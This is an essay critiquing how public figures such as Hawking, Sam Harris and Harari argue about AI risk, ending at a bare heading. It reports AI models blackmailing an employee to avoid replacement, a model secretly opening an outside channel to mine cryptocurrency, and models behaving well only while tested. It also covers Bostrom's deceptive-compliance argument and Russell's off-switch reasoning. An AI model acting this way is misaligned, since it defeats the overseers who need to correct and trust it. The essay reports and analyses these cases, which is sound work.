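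Harris argued that minds can go far beyond ours. He put a chicken, the rest of us and the mathematician John von Neumann on one spectrum of intelligence, and said that it very probably extended much further. He also argued that speed alone would be enough. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is right, since a million weeks is about 19,000 years. But a machine with faster circuits doesn't necessarily think that much faster, because one thought may take far more steps in a machine than in a brain. And 20,000 years of thinking about a new drug would not include testing it on patients. Harris's claim that minds can go far beyond ours doesn't depend on the 20,000-year figure, though. Evolution had to work with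 slow cells and a skull small enough to pass through a birth canal, and it would be a strange coincidence if that had produced the cleverest mind possible.

So the argument that superintelligence will come eventually is fairly strong, provided that people don't stop developing AI and progress doesn't level off. The rest of the case is weaker. Harris said that machines would be so much more competent than us that "the slightest divergence" between their goals and ours could destroy us. He illustrated this with ants, as Hawking had done eight months earlier, and the comparison has the same gap. It is easy to grant that the goals will diverge slightly, because nobody specifies anything perfectly. But Harris also needs to show that a slight divergence would be so dangerous, and he didn't try, even though people mostly survive living among others whose goals differ slightly from their own.

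Harris did a little more to show that we couldn't correct the machines. He asked how anyone could understand, let alone constrain, a mind working that fast. He also said that with an AI that can change itself, we seem to have only one chance to get the initial conditions right. But he gave no reason why a machine would resist correction, and if it didn't, we would have as many chances as we liked.

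Some of the harms Harris described would happen even if the machines did exactly what their owners wanted. With a perfectly safe design, he still expected a few trillionaires to flourish while the rest of the world was "free to starve". He also thought that a mere rumour of a breakthrough in Silicon Valley might provoke Russia or China, because a six-month lead would amount to 500,000 years of work. His argument that we could destroy ourselves is more convincing than his argument that machines could destroy us, because beyond the arrival of superintelligence it mainly requires a fairly ordinary view of how governments and rich people behave, although it also relies on the doubtful figure for the machines' speed.

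### What Bostrom and Russell add

Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kind just by becoming clever. Like Omohundro, he thought that a wide range of goals would give a machine reason to protect itself and gather resources. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduced an interview with Steven Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. On Bostrom's account it needn't, but a machine could still have reason to seek power as a means to some other goal.

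Bostrom also gave a reason to think we might get only one chance. A machine that understood its situation would behave well while it was weak, because its makers would correct it if it didn't. Once they could no longer correct it, it could stop cooperating. Its good behaviour in tests would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do later. Harris's remark about initial conditions sounds arbitrary without an argument like this.

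Stuart Russell has argued that even a slight divergence between a machine's objective and what people want can be dangerous. If the objective leaves out something people care about, the machine will often push that thing to an extreme for even a small gain in what the objective includes. Suppose a city tells a machine to minimise commuters' travel time without mentioning noise. If sending empty trains past people's bedrooms all night would save each commuter one second in the morning, the machine will send them. A less capable machine given the same flawed instructions would do less damage because it would not discover that saving.

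In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell went on to propose a remedy, which is to build machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of costing the owner 20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If it first lets the owner switch it off, and the owner knows which case is the real one, the bad outcome never happens, and the expected value is

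0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

So the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, the owner's veto would add nothing, and the machine would have no such reason to wait. The calculation assumes that the owner judges correctly, which people often don't. It is also much easier to write down than to build into a large AI system. Still, it shows that whether a machine resists correction depends partly on its design.

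Neither Hawking nor Harris told his audience about ideas like this. Hawking wanted research to begin at once, not "the night before the first strong AI is switched on", and Harris wanted something like a Manhattan Project. Their listeners learned that there was a problem but not what working on it might involve.

| Step in the fuller argument | Hawking | Harris in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can far exceed human intelligence | Kept | Kept, with the most argument |
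| A clever machine can have almost any goal | Kept on Reddit; distorted in the book by "a will of its own" | Dropped |
| Small errors in a goal can do great harm | Dropped | Asserted without argument |
| Most goals give a reason to survive and gain resources | Kept on Reddit, dropped from the book | Dropped |
| Good behaviour in tests may not last | Dropped | Dropped |
| There may be only one chance to get it right | Asserted in the book | Asserted, with speed as partial support |
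| Some designs may be easier to correct | Dropped | Dropped |

The retellings had some advantages over the original. The anthill takes a few seconds to explain and addresses a misunderstanding that researchers were tired of correcting. Harris also said that a talk about a coming famine would upset people, whereas they find death by science fiction fun to think about, and he included himself. This might explain why people who accept the argument so often do nothing about it.

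### What Harris has argued in 2025 and 2026

Harris has returned to AI several times on his podcast, Making Sense. In the 2025 episode *Countdown to Superintelligence*, he and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the predictions in Kokotajlo's essay "AI 2027" and the ability of language models to deceive people deliberately. Later that year Harris interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would necessarily end humanity. In that interview, Soares made the point about survival that Harris had left out of his talk. "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead," he said, borrowing an example that Russell had made well known.

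By April 2026 Sam Harris was making a version of this point himself. His guest on Making Sense's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026) was Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology. In The Singju Post's (2026) transcript, Sam Harris said we should expect deception, manipulation and unforeseeable intermediate goals, given what intelligence is. This improves on the 2016 talk, but it attributes too much to intelligence. A clever machine has no reason to deceive people unless it has a goal they might obstruct. Sam Harris still needs a separate argument that its goals will conflict with ours.

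His guest, Tristan Harris, cited two cases as evidence. In the first, Anthropic gave an AI model access to the emails of a fictional company, in which staff discussed replacing the model, and it tried to blackmail an employee to prevent this. He said models from other companies did the same between 79% and 96% of the time. In the second, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba was training opened a secret channel to the outside world and began mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do.

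Sam Harris had no such examples in 2016. They make it much easier to believe that a system will adopt means its makers never intended, but they are less clear evidence about whether people could correct it. Anthropic trained most of the blackmail out of a later model, and Alibaba's security team noticed the odd network traffic. But as Tristan Harris pointed out, models have become better at recognising tests and change their behaviour when they do, which is roughly the problem Bostrom described.

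Much of the conversation was about the race to build AI. Sam Harris thought the fear of losing to China was the argument people found hardest to escape. He suggested that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might now be the best case, if it frightened both governments into cooperating. In 2016 he had seen nothing that would slow the race. Ten years later he could imagine it slowing, but only after an accident. He still thought that even a perfectly aligned AI would cause enormous trouble, because it would permanently take most jobs, just as computers have taken the title of best chess player.

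Harris was puzzled by Geoffrey Hinton, who had shown little concern about alignment for years and then became one of the most worried people in the field. As Harris understood it, Hinton changed his mind because progress had been faster than anyone expected, which Harris called a non sequitur. But Harris himself had argued in 2016 that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If that is true, faster progress makes it more likely that superintelligence will arrive before the safety work is finished, so Hinton was right to worry more.

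### Fame in one field and expertise in another

The most common complaint about Hawking was that he was an expert on black holes but knew little about computers. In *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018), Mind Matters asked whether doomsday headlines and fame could substitute for deep knowledge. It quoted the science writer Michael Brooks, whose review of Hawking's last book called its observations on AI "curiously prosaic".

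This is correct as a point about authority. Hawking's belief in the danger was, by itself, a poor reason to believe in it. But readers can judge much of the argument without caring who made it. They can follow Omohundro's point about survival without knowing any physics or programming. Other questions require specialist knowledge, such as how well engineers can specify a goal or how quickly a system could improve its own design. Readers who can't assess those questions have to trust somebody, and Hawking was not the best person to trust on them.

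Hawking's defenders can reply that he didn't work alone. *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, a notice from Cambridge's CSER, presented the 2014 article as the joint work of all four authors. Russell's name is good evidence that the article got the technical ideas right, but much weaker evidence that other AI researchers agreed, since Russell was already worried. It also doesn't show that the Reddit answers or the book were accurate, although Hawking relied on Omohundro in the Reddit answers and credited him.

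Harris is open to the same complaint and has more or less conceded it. In the 2026 conversation he described himself as "just a consumer of the news" about AI, and said the main conclusions had been obvious to him for ten years anyway. Thinking about what intelligence is took him a long way towards expecting superintelligence. It helped him less with what a superintelligence would want, and he did better on that question after talking to people who had worked on it.

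Brooks's word "prosaic" may count in Hawking's favour. Hawking was mostly passing on other people's arguments, and a non-specialist who does that accurately is less likely to mislead than one who improvises. The chapter on AI is weakest where he seems to be reasoning for himself. He claimed that an earthworm's brain works much as a computer does, and that evolution rules out any qualitative difference between a worm's brain and a person's, so computers could in principle match us. But evolution produces qualitative differences all the time by small steps, such as the ability of birds to fly, which their distant ancestors lacked. Hawking didn't need the comparison with worms, because the 2014 article had already made the better argument that no physical law stands in the way, and a physicist's opinion on that question was worth having.

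## Harari and the recasting of AI risk as a threat to culture and democracy

In *Sapiens*, Yuval Noah Harari explained human history by our ability to share stories, and in his 2023 warning about AI he asked what would happen once something other than a human could tell them. The argument that Hawking and Harris retold assumes a machine that can outplan people and has goals that conflict with theirs, but Harari's warning depends on neither assumption.

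### The argument from stories

Harari published the argument twice within five weeks. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, gave a short version in The New York Times on 24 March. His co-authors, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founded the Center for Humane Technology. Harari then wrote a fuller version alone for The Economist, which Ynetnews republished as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. The steps are roughly these:

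1. Strangers can cooperate in their millions because they believe the same stories. Money, laws and gods all depend on stories in this sense.
2. People make these stories out of language.
3. AI can now produce language, and may soon do it better than the average person.
4. So AI can change what people believe, and with it the institutions that depend on their beliefs.

Harari and colleagues thought an AI could control people through language. It would not need to be conscious or have a body, and it would not have to wire people's brains to a computer, as the machines do in the film *The Matrix*. To have somebody shot, it could get people to pull the trigger by telling them the right story.

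Harari uses the word "story" very broadly, and some of the institutions he lists depend on more than belief. People want dollars partly because the US government demands taxes in dollars and can imprison those who don't pay. The weakest step in his argument, though, is from producing language to changing what people believe. Text was plentiful before chatbots, and most of it goes unread. Harari pointed out that followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, treated anonymous online posts as sacred texts, and he suggested that a machine might soon write such texts. A machine could already write many of them, but none would start a cult unless people read it and came to trust it.

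Harari thinks people will trust AI because they form intimate relationships with it. In the *Economist* essay, he recalled Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after saying in 2022 that the chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but he was interested that Lemoine had risked a lucrative job for the sake of a program. He explained the idea more fully in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026), an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in *The New York Times*. He argued that an article may get your attention without changing your mind, but a best friend who drops little hints for months might change it. He thought arguing with a bot would be useless, because it has no opinions to change and can use everything you say to influence yours.

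Harari sees AI as a threat to democracy because he regards democracy as a conversation, which breaks down when people can't tell who is human. He told a United Nations summit in July 2023 that it was now possible to create billions of "fake people" (Fortune, 2023). He thought trust would then collapse and that dictatorships might manage without it, according to another Fortune article (2023).

*Nexus*, his 2024 book on the history of information, sets this in a longer account of how societies handle error. As he told Klein, truth takes effort to find and is often painful, whereas anyone can invent a flattering fiction. Liberal societies rely on elections, independent courts and a free press to notice their mistakes. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* identified two threats to this arrangement in the book, digital totalitarianism and a digital anarchy in which public debate becomes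 too chaotic to settle anything. Gardels's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* takes its title from Harari's description of AI.

### How it differs from the argument about losing control

In the argument about control, a machine resists correction because correction would stop it from achieving its goal. In Harari's argument, the machine may be doing exactly what its owner wants. A company that wants people to spend longer on its app, or a party that wants their votes, could use an obedient AI to win their affection. Solving alignment wouldn't prevent this, and labeling every chatbot wouldn't stop a superintelligence that had escaped its makers. Either argument could therefore be right even if the other is wrong.

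They also need different evidence. The blackmail experiment that Tristan Harris described to Sam Harris has little bearing on whether chatbots will damage elections. Harari relies mostly on history and on social media, which he and his co-authors called humanity's first contact with AI. The programs behind news feeds only chose which posts people saw, yet Harari and colleagues believed that this had been enough to increase polarisation and unravel democracy. (They opened with a survey in which half the AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, but the rest of the article would stand without it.)

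The harms Harari warns of can begin much sooner. In 2023 he asked readers to imagine what AI would do to the next American presidential race. He was less consistent about when people would be living in a culture made by machines. In March he and his co-authors expected it "soon", in April he thought it might happen "in the coming decades", and in September he thought it very likely that AI would "eat up all of human culture" within a few years, as Fortune (2023) reported. Such a change would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never recover from it. Harari and his co-authors feared a "curtain of illusions" that nobody could tear away or even notice, but they gave no reason to think it would be permanent. People have eventually given up many false beliefs in the past.

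His remedies are more ordinary too. The Economist essay asked for safety checks before release, on the model of the US regulator that approves medicines, and for a law requiring any AI to disclose that it is one. In July 2023 he added prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who let bots run wild, and a minimum level of spending on safety, as Fortune reported. In *Nexus* he took up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money: governments should outlaw fake humans as firmly as they outlaw fake banknotes. He saw no conflict with free speech, because bots have no right to it. (He later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence as well.)

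*What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?* (Tony, 2024) reproduces an essay, adapted from the book, in which Harari wrote that such laws didn't already exist because nobody could create fake humans before AI. This is not quite right, since a California law has prohibited people since 2019 from using undisclosed bots to mislead someone into a purchase or a vote. But a state law does little to stop a propagandist in another country, and Harari's version would face the same difficulty.

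Disclosure also does nothing about the danger Harari now stresses most. He told Klein in May 2026 that the "real danger" was millions of AI boyfriends and girlfriends changing the psychology of the next generation. A label would help a voter who mistakes a chatbot for a neighbour in an online argument, but someone who has fallen in love with a companion chatbot usually knows it is a machine. Lemoine, who worked on LaMDA, had no doubt that it was one. Even in politics, a label may achieve little. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) found that policy arguments persuaded people about equally well with and without the label.

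### What experiments show about AI persuasion

A study Harari cites in *Nexus* is less alarming than it sounds in Philosophy Now, which mentions it as showing that people saw through disinformation written by humans but fell for disinformation written by AI. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023), Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani showed 697 people short posts about subjects such as vaccines and climate change and asked whether each was accurate. People recognised false posts slightly less often when GPT-3, an early language model, had written them (about 89% of the time, against 92% for posts by humans). They recognised true posts much more often when GPT-3 had written them (84% against 72%).

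Later experiments used conversation, which is closer to what Harari has in mind. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models did change opinions, and training them specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more effective. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. These results count against Harari's expectation that machines would win people over by finding each person's weaknesses, but they support his more general fear that persuasion will become separated from truth.

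AI, which Harari worried would write scriptures for the next QAnon, can also talk people out of conspiracy theories if someone tells it to. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked over 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

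The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and talked to the machine for only a few minutes, whereas Harari worries about a friendship that lasts for months. Fang and colleagues (2025) came closer to that in a four-week trial of chatbot use with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Nobody has yet shown whether a long relationship with a chatbot changes how people vote.

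There was also less fake content than many people expected in 2024, a year of elections around the world. Meta reported that AI-made material accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and its fact-checkers could rate only what they noticed. But the figure fits the earlier objection that the supply of false stories never limited their influence.

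### The critics' case

One complaint is that Harari and his allies have moved an old fear of social media to AI. Tristan Harris gave his own answer on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), saying that he and Raskin turned to AI after people inside the AI companies called them in January 2023. The complaint gets the history wrong in Harari's case, because he argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), four years before ChatGPT, that AI could erase many practical advantages of democracy and concentrate power in a small elite.

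A better version of the complaint is that Harari's case assumes social media had the effects he describes, which researchers still dispute. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones for three months around the 2020 US election, and found no measurable change in polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds on X, and found a small change in how warmly they felt towards the other party. Neither study found anything close to the unravelling of democracy, though an experiment that changes a few people's feeds can't measure the effects of a whole country using algorithmic feeds.

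Harari uses the phrase "alien intelligence" to mean that AI isn't organic and may think in ways that people don't. Another objection to the phrase is that companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and Harari accepted that AI would at first imitate people. At the CogX festival in September 2023, he said that people would be terrified to hear that an alien species was coming in five years, even if it might cure cancer, because it would take away our power to control the world. This comparison, which Fortune also reported, assumes its conclusion, because the audience is frightened by his own claim that the aliens will take control.

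Klein suggested that AI may be having nearly the opposite effect on culture. Different models tend to converge on similar, fairly moderate answers, and people on X ask its chatbot, Grok, to check dubious claims. Harari agreed there was "a chance" of this. He thought it was hard to train a model to lie about one subject without making it worse at others, so it would be difficult to build a good Russian AI that called Russia a democracy. This is a large concession, because AI might then strengthen the self-correction mechanisms he wants to protect.

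Harari has increasingly described AIs as immigrants. At Davos in January 2026, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he listed the usual complaints about immigrants, that they take jobs, change the culture and may be disloyal. He wasn't sure these were true of all human immigrants but said they would definitely be true of AI. The comparison is memorable and may reach people who worry about borders but have never thought about AI. Klein pointed out a flaw in it, that human immigrants come because they want to, while rich companies and governments are bringing AI in. Harari agreed, but the comparison still draws attention away from the people responsible.

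He then asked whether countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and sue. The law already treats companies this way, along with some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India, but human beings make all the decisions for them. An AI could make its own decisions, so there might one day be millions of companies run without people. Harari wants a law against AI personhood. Klein objected that legal personhood can also create accountability, since it gives people somebody to sue. Harari replied that AI companies wanted personhood for AIs in order to escape liability. He cited the bots that already spread lies on social media, for which almost nobody is liable. But no law recognises those bots as persons. A rule that made their owners pay for the damage would address the problem more directly than a ban on personhood.

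His prediction about finance is more convincing. Harari expects that once AI designs financial products, people will understand them as little as a horse at a market understands the coins it sees change hands. He reminded Klein that before the crash of 2008 almost nobody, including the politicians who were supposed to regulate them, understood the bundled debts that caused much of it. When Klein said that markets were already beyond anyone's understanding, Harari answered that until now a person had to understand enough to make the decision. The flash crash of 2010 suggests that this was already untrue in parts of the market, so his worry is less new than he implies, though still reasonable.

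Free-market economists object more to Harari's proposed remedy than to his warning. Econlib described his argument as more sophisticated than "the usual Luddite scare" but called it an illusion to expect the state to control the danger.

### Harari in 2026

Harari has moved closer to the argument he once set aside. He now usually starts from the claim that AI is an agent, not a tool. He told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, that a knife can't decide whether to cut salad or kill someone, but a drone with AI could choose which building to hit. In August he told The Economist that on current trends AI would quite plausibly surpass people within ten years and take control. According to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), he denied that this was inevitable and complained that company heads who say it is are excusing themselves. El Mostrador's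 *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) used a version of his warning in its headline, in which we might have passed some critical thresholds by 2028.

In October Harari told an audience in London that there was no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. The Nerve published an extract as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who is just as worried, has offered the counterexample of a baby and its mother. This shows that intelligence alone doesn't determine who is in control. But evolution gave mothers strong reasons to respond to a crying baby, so the example is reassuring only if someone can build something similar into a machine.

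Harari is less careful in his claims about AI systems themselves than in his claims about culture. At Davos he said that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". The blackmail experiment is a serious finding, but it does not come close to showing that AI agents have a will. He also repeated a claim that AIs had coined a name for human beings, "the watchers", and his stated source was that he had heard it that day.

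### Kissinger, Lanier and the popes

Other people from outside AI research have made a cultural or moral case, but they disagree with Harari about the problem. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, raised his concern before chatbots became popular. In his 2018 Atlantic essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*, he worried about machines that reach correct answers by a process nobody can follow. Modern societies expect people in authority to give reasons, and Kissinger thought they might stop expecting this if they came to rely on such answers. Harari's example of the horse at the market derives from this idea.

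Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works for Microsoft, rejects the idea of AI as an alien. In his 2023 New Yorker essay, *There Is No A.I.*, he argued that a language model is best understood as a new way of combining what many people have written, and that treating it as a creature makes it harder to manage. He wanted systems to trace whose work contributed to an answer, so that those people could be credited and paid. Lanier has a conflict of interest because Microsoft has invested heavily in AI, but his proposal would cost the company money. It is also more specific than most of what Harari has suggested.

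The popes have added a view of human worth to the debate. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and asked them to ban autonomous weapons. In *Antiqua et nova* (2025), two Vatican departments wrote that a person's dignity doesn't depend on skills or cognitive achievements. After his election in May 2025, Pope Leo linked his name to Leo XIII, who had written about workers in the industrial revolution. A year later, he warned about AI in his first encyclical.

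Harari claimed at Davos that our identity will collapse if we go on defining ourselves by our ability to think in words, but someone who accepts the Vatican's account never defined people that way. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, made a secular version of this point when she said that we still admire Usain Bolt although a robot could run faster. Harari replied that nobody had ever based human identity on running. But chess is a form of thinking, and people still play it and follow human champions even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. Tracey seems to be right about activities that people value for the effort. Few people want a financial adviser for that reason, and when Harari asked whether the audience would follow a human adviser or an AI that gave better advice, the AI was the fairly obvious answer.

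Harari is less persuasive on religion. He said that Judaism gives ultimate authority to words in books, so an AI that had read all those books would become its greatest expert. But in a well-known story from the Talmud, a voice from heaven takes one rabbi's side in a legal dispute, and the other rabbis overrule it on the ground that the law is no longer in heaven and the majority decides. A community that accepts this principle would presumably feel able to overrule an AI too.

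Harari's answer to the identity crisis is religious in a broad sense, and while it may be good advice, governments can't do much with it. In an Oxford lecture reported in InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026), he compared machine-made thoughts to factory-made furniture and didn't think they were bad in themselves. He argued that people would stay free as long as they didn't identify with every thought that came into their heads, and that AI might push them to look for a truth beyond words.

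### Whom the argument reaches

Defenders can say that Harari reaches people who have no patience with talk of extinction. Carole Cadwalladr, the journalist who hosted the London event, described herself as "pretty sceptical of AI doomers". She took him seriously because he had correctly diagnosed the threat from Silicon Valley when she interviewed him in 2015. According to The Nerve, a capacity crowd of 900 came on a Monday evening and kept shouting questions when she tried to end the event. But they had come to hear a famous author, so their interest is weak evidence of how the wider public would respond.

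Listeners also have to accept less to agree with the argument. Someone who agrees with LeCun that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves can still want to know whether the voice on the phone is human. Parents can worry about a child who spends more time talking to a chatbot than to friends without having a view about superintelligence. Harari's first proposal, that an AI should have to disclose that it is an AI, would cost little and be easy to reverse if it proved pointless.

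Harari's audience may misunderstand what other people fear. He told Klein that robots shooting people in the street were not the main danger, but researchers who worry about losing control of AI don't mainly expect that either. A listener could reasonably conclude that a law on chatbots and some care with children would deal with the risk from AI, which Harari himself no longer believes.

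## What actors, royals and political opposites add by signing together

When Harari signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, he joined Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist. None of them has special knowledge of how to control a machine. Campaigners collect such names partly because famous people have audiences that researchers lack. They also hope that a list with both Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser will be hard to dismiss as partisan. Two of the best-known lists, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) and the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), say in their introductions that they also aim to create "common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who share their concern.

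### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. This matters when people will act only if they expect others to act too. For example, five members of a parliamentary committee might all privately think that AI is dangerous. Each would say so in public if she expected at least two others to join her, but each believes she is the only one, so nobody speaks. If a pollster privately told each member that the other four shared her view, they might still stay silent, because each could think that the others hadn't been told. If the pollster instead read out the result with all five in the room, each would know that the others had heard it too, and they could speak without much fear of being the only one.

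A published list of names lets everyone see that others share a concern, so an actor's signature can help even if the actor knows nothing about AI. A politician who worries about looking foolish can see that popular people have raised the subject without being laughed at. This doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since a list of celebrities who feared a harmless food additive could make that fear respectable in the same way.

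The argument also assumes that many people are already worried but keeping quiet about it, which was plausible in 2023. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said then that even people in the field commonly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". On 30 May his organisation published a 22-word sentence asking the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The researcher David Krueger had suggested using one sentence so that more people could agree to it. Hendrycks left out remedies because he thought a long list of them would dilute the message.

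Bill Gates, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the musician Grimes and the comedian Ramy Youssef signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, but the organisers gave the entertainers little prominence. Their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies, and named no actor or musician among the notable signatories. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The statement clearly prompted his response, but it would probably have done so without the entertainers' signatures.

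The list was also easy to challenge. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that some of the people warning about AI had invested billions of dollars in the companies building it. Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* that, seven weeks later, more than 1,300 people signed a letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. Anyone who saw both lists learned that experts disagreed, which was less useful to the campaigners than the first list alone.

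### Hollywood and the California bill

The entertainers mattered much more the following year. On 24 September 2024 more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and others in the industry published a letter asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill about the most advanced AI models. Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill and Pedro Pascal were among the signatories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). The bill would have required developers to have a way to shut their models down and to share their safety plans with the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model caused harm.

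One of the signatories reportedly wrote the letter, so the celebrities may have done more of the work themselves than in the other cases. But they didn't try to cross party lines. Many were well-known Democrats writing to a Democratic governor, and they reminded him, "We voted for you". The bill's opponents included Meta and OpenAI, but also senior Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. The opponents did claim political breadth. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) describes its signatories as coming "from across the ideological spectrum".

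Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that the fate of a bill like this could depend on "who the last person on the call was", suggesting that supporters with famous friends might be able to sway him. He vetoed the bill five days after the letter. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

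The actors could make a veto more embarrassing, but they were poorly placed to argue about where a legal threshold should fall. The governor could agree with their concern and still veto the bill over its details. Large technology companies were also pressing him to veto it, so the details may not have been his only reason.

Self-interest is a poor explanation for performers' support of SB 1047, because the bill would not have saved any acting jobs. Newsom had signed bills protecting actors' digital likenesses the week before the letter, and the signatories thanked him for those and argued that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". But Hollywood's actors and writers had gone on strike in 2023, partly over how studios would use AI, and the leaders of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, signed the letter. Self-interest might still have affected the performers' judgement, because someone who is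 angry with AI companies over her job may like any law that the companies oppose.

The bill's sponsors claimed a partial success. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024) credited the bill with bringing AI safety "to forefront of a national movement". A year later Newsom signed a related law, SB 53, which made AI companies disclose their safety protocols, protected whistleblowers and set up a way to report serious incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The letter may have made the subject harder for him to drop. But the same state senator, Scott Wiener, was behind both bills, and Newsom had promised in his veto message to keep working on legislation, so there are good explanations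 for SB 53 that do not involve the letter.

### A prince, a populist and a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The musicians Kate Bush and will.i.am signed it, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The range of names probably helped the story spread. The conservative group Turning Point USA covered the statement on its website when there were just over 29,000 signatures.

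The statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October and 71,390 in late July 2026, so about nine-tenths of them came in roughly the first ten days. The July total included 5,000 from Ekō, a campaign group that ran the same petition. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures on its open letters with email verification, duplicate filters and a human reviewer. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, written when the statement came out, the forum user plex (2025) thought that Ekō's version involved less checking. Removing all 5,000 would make little difference to the total, and even an accurate count would only show how many people had heard of the statement and chosen to sign.

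A poll gives a better idea of what the public thinks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reported the results of a national US poll that the institute released with the statement. In it, 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because respondents who didn't support the present course may have been undecided.

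The institute went further in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Hendrycks had avoided a long list of proposals, but this declaration has 33 principles. They include the prohibition on superintelligence, labels for AI-made content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Hardin (2026) explained in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. People who attended those meetings presumably knew what they were endorsing, which no one can assume about people who signed by email.

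*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* let later endorsers sign through a web form, and by its count the totals eventually reached 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The number of organisations is less impressive than it sounds. The list includes large unions, an evangelical association and the consumer group Public Citizen, but also INLP Pickups and Travel Lemming. More than ten organisations appear twice, and many already existed to campaign about AI, including the Future of Life Institute itself.

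People will find things to disagree with in a declaration of 33 principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, supported the "spirit" of the declaration, but in its own statement it rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and asked for stronger bargaining rights. The Project Liberty Institute thought the provisions on legal liability needed more work. The organisers published both reservations, so readers can at least see where these two signers differ from the rest.

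### What a politically mixed list is evidence of

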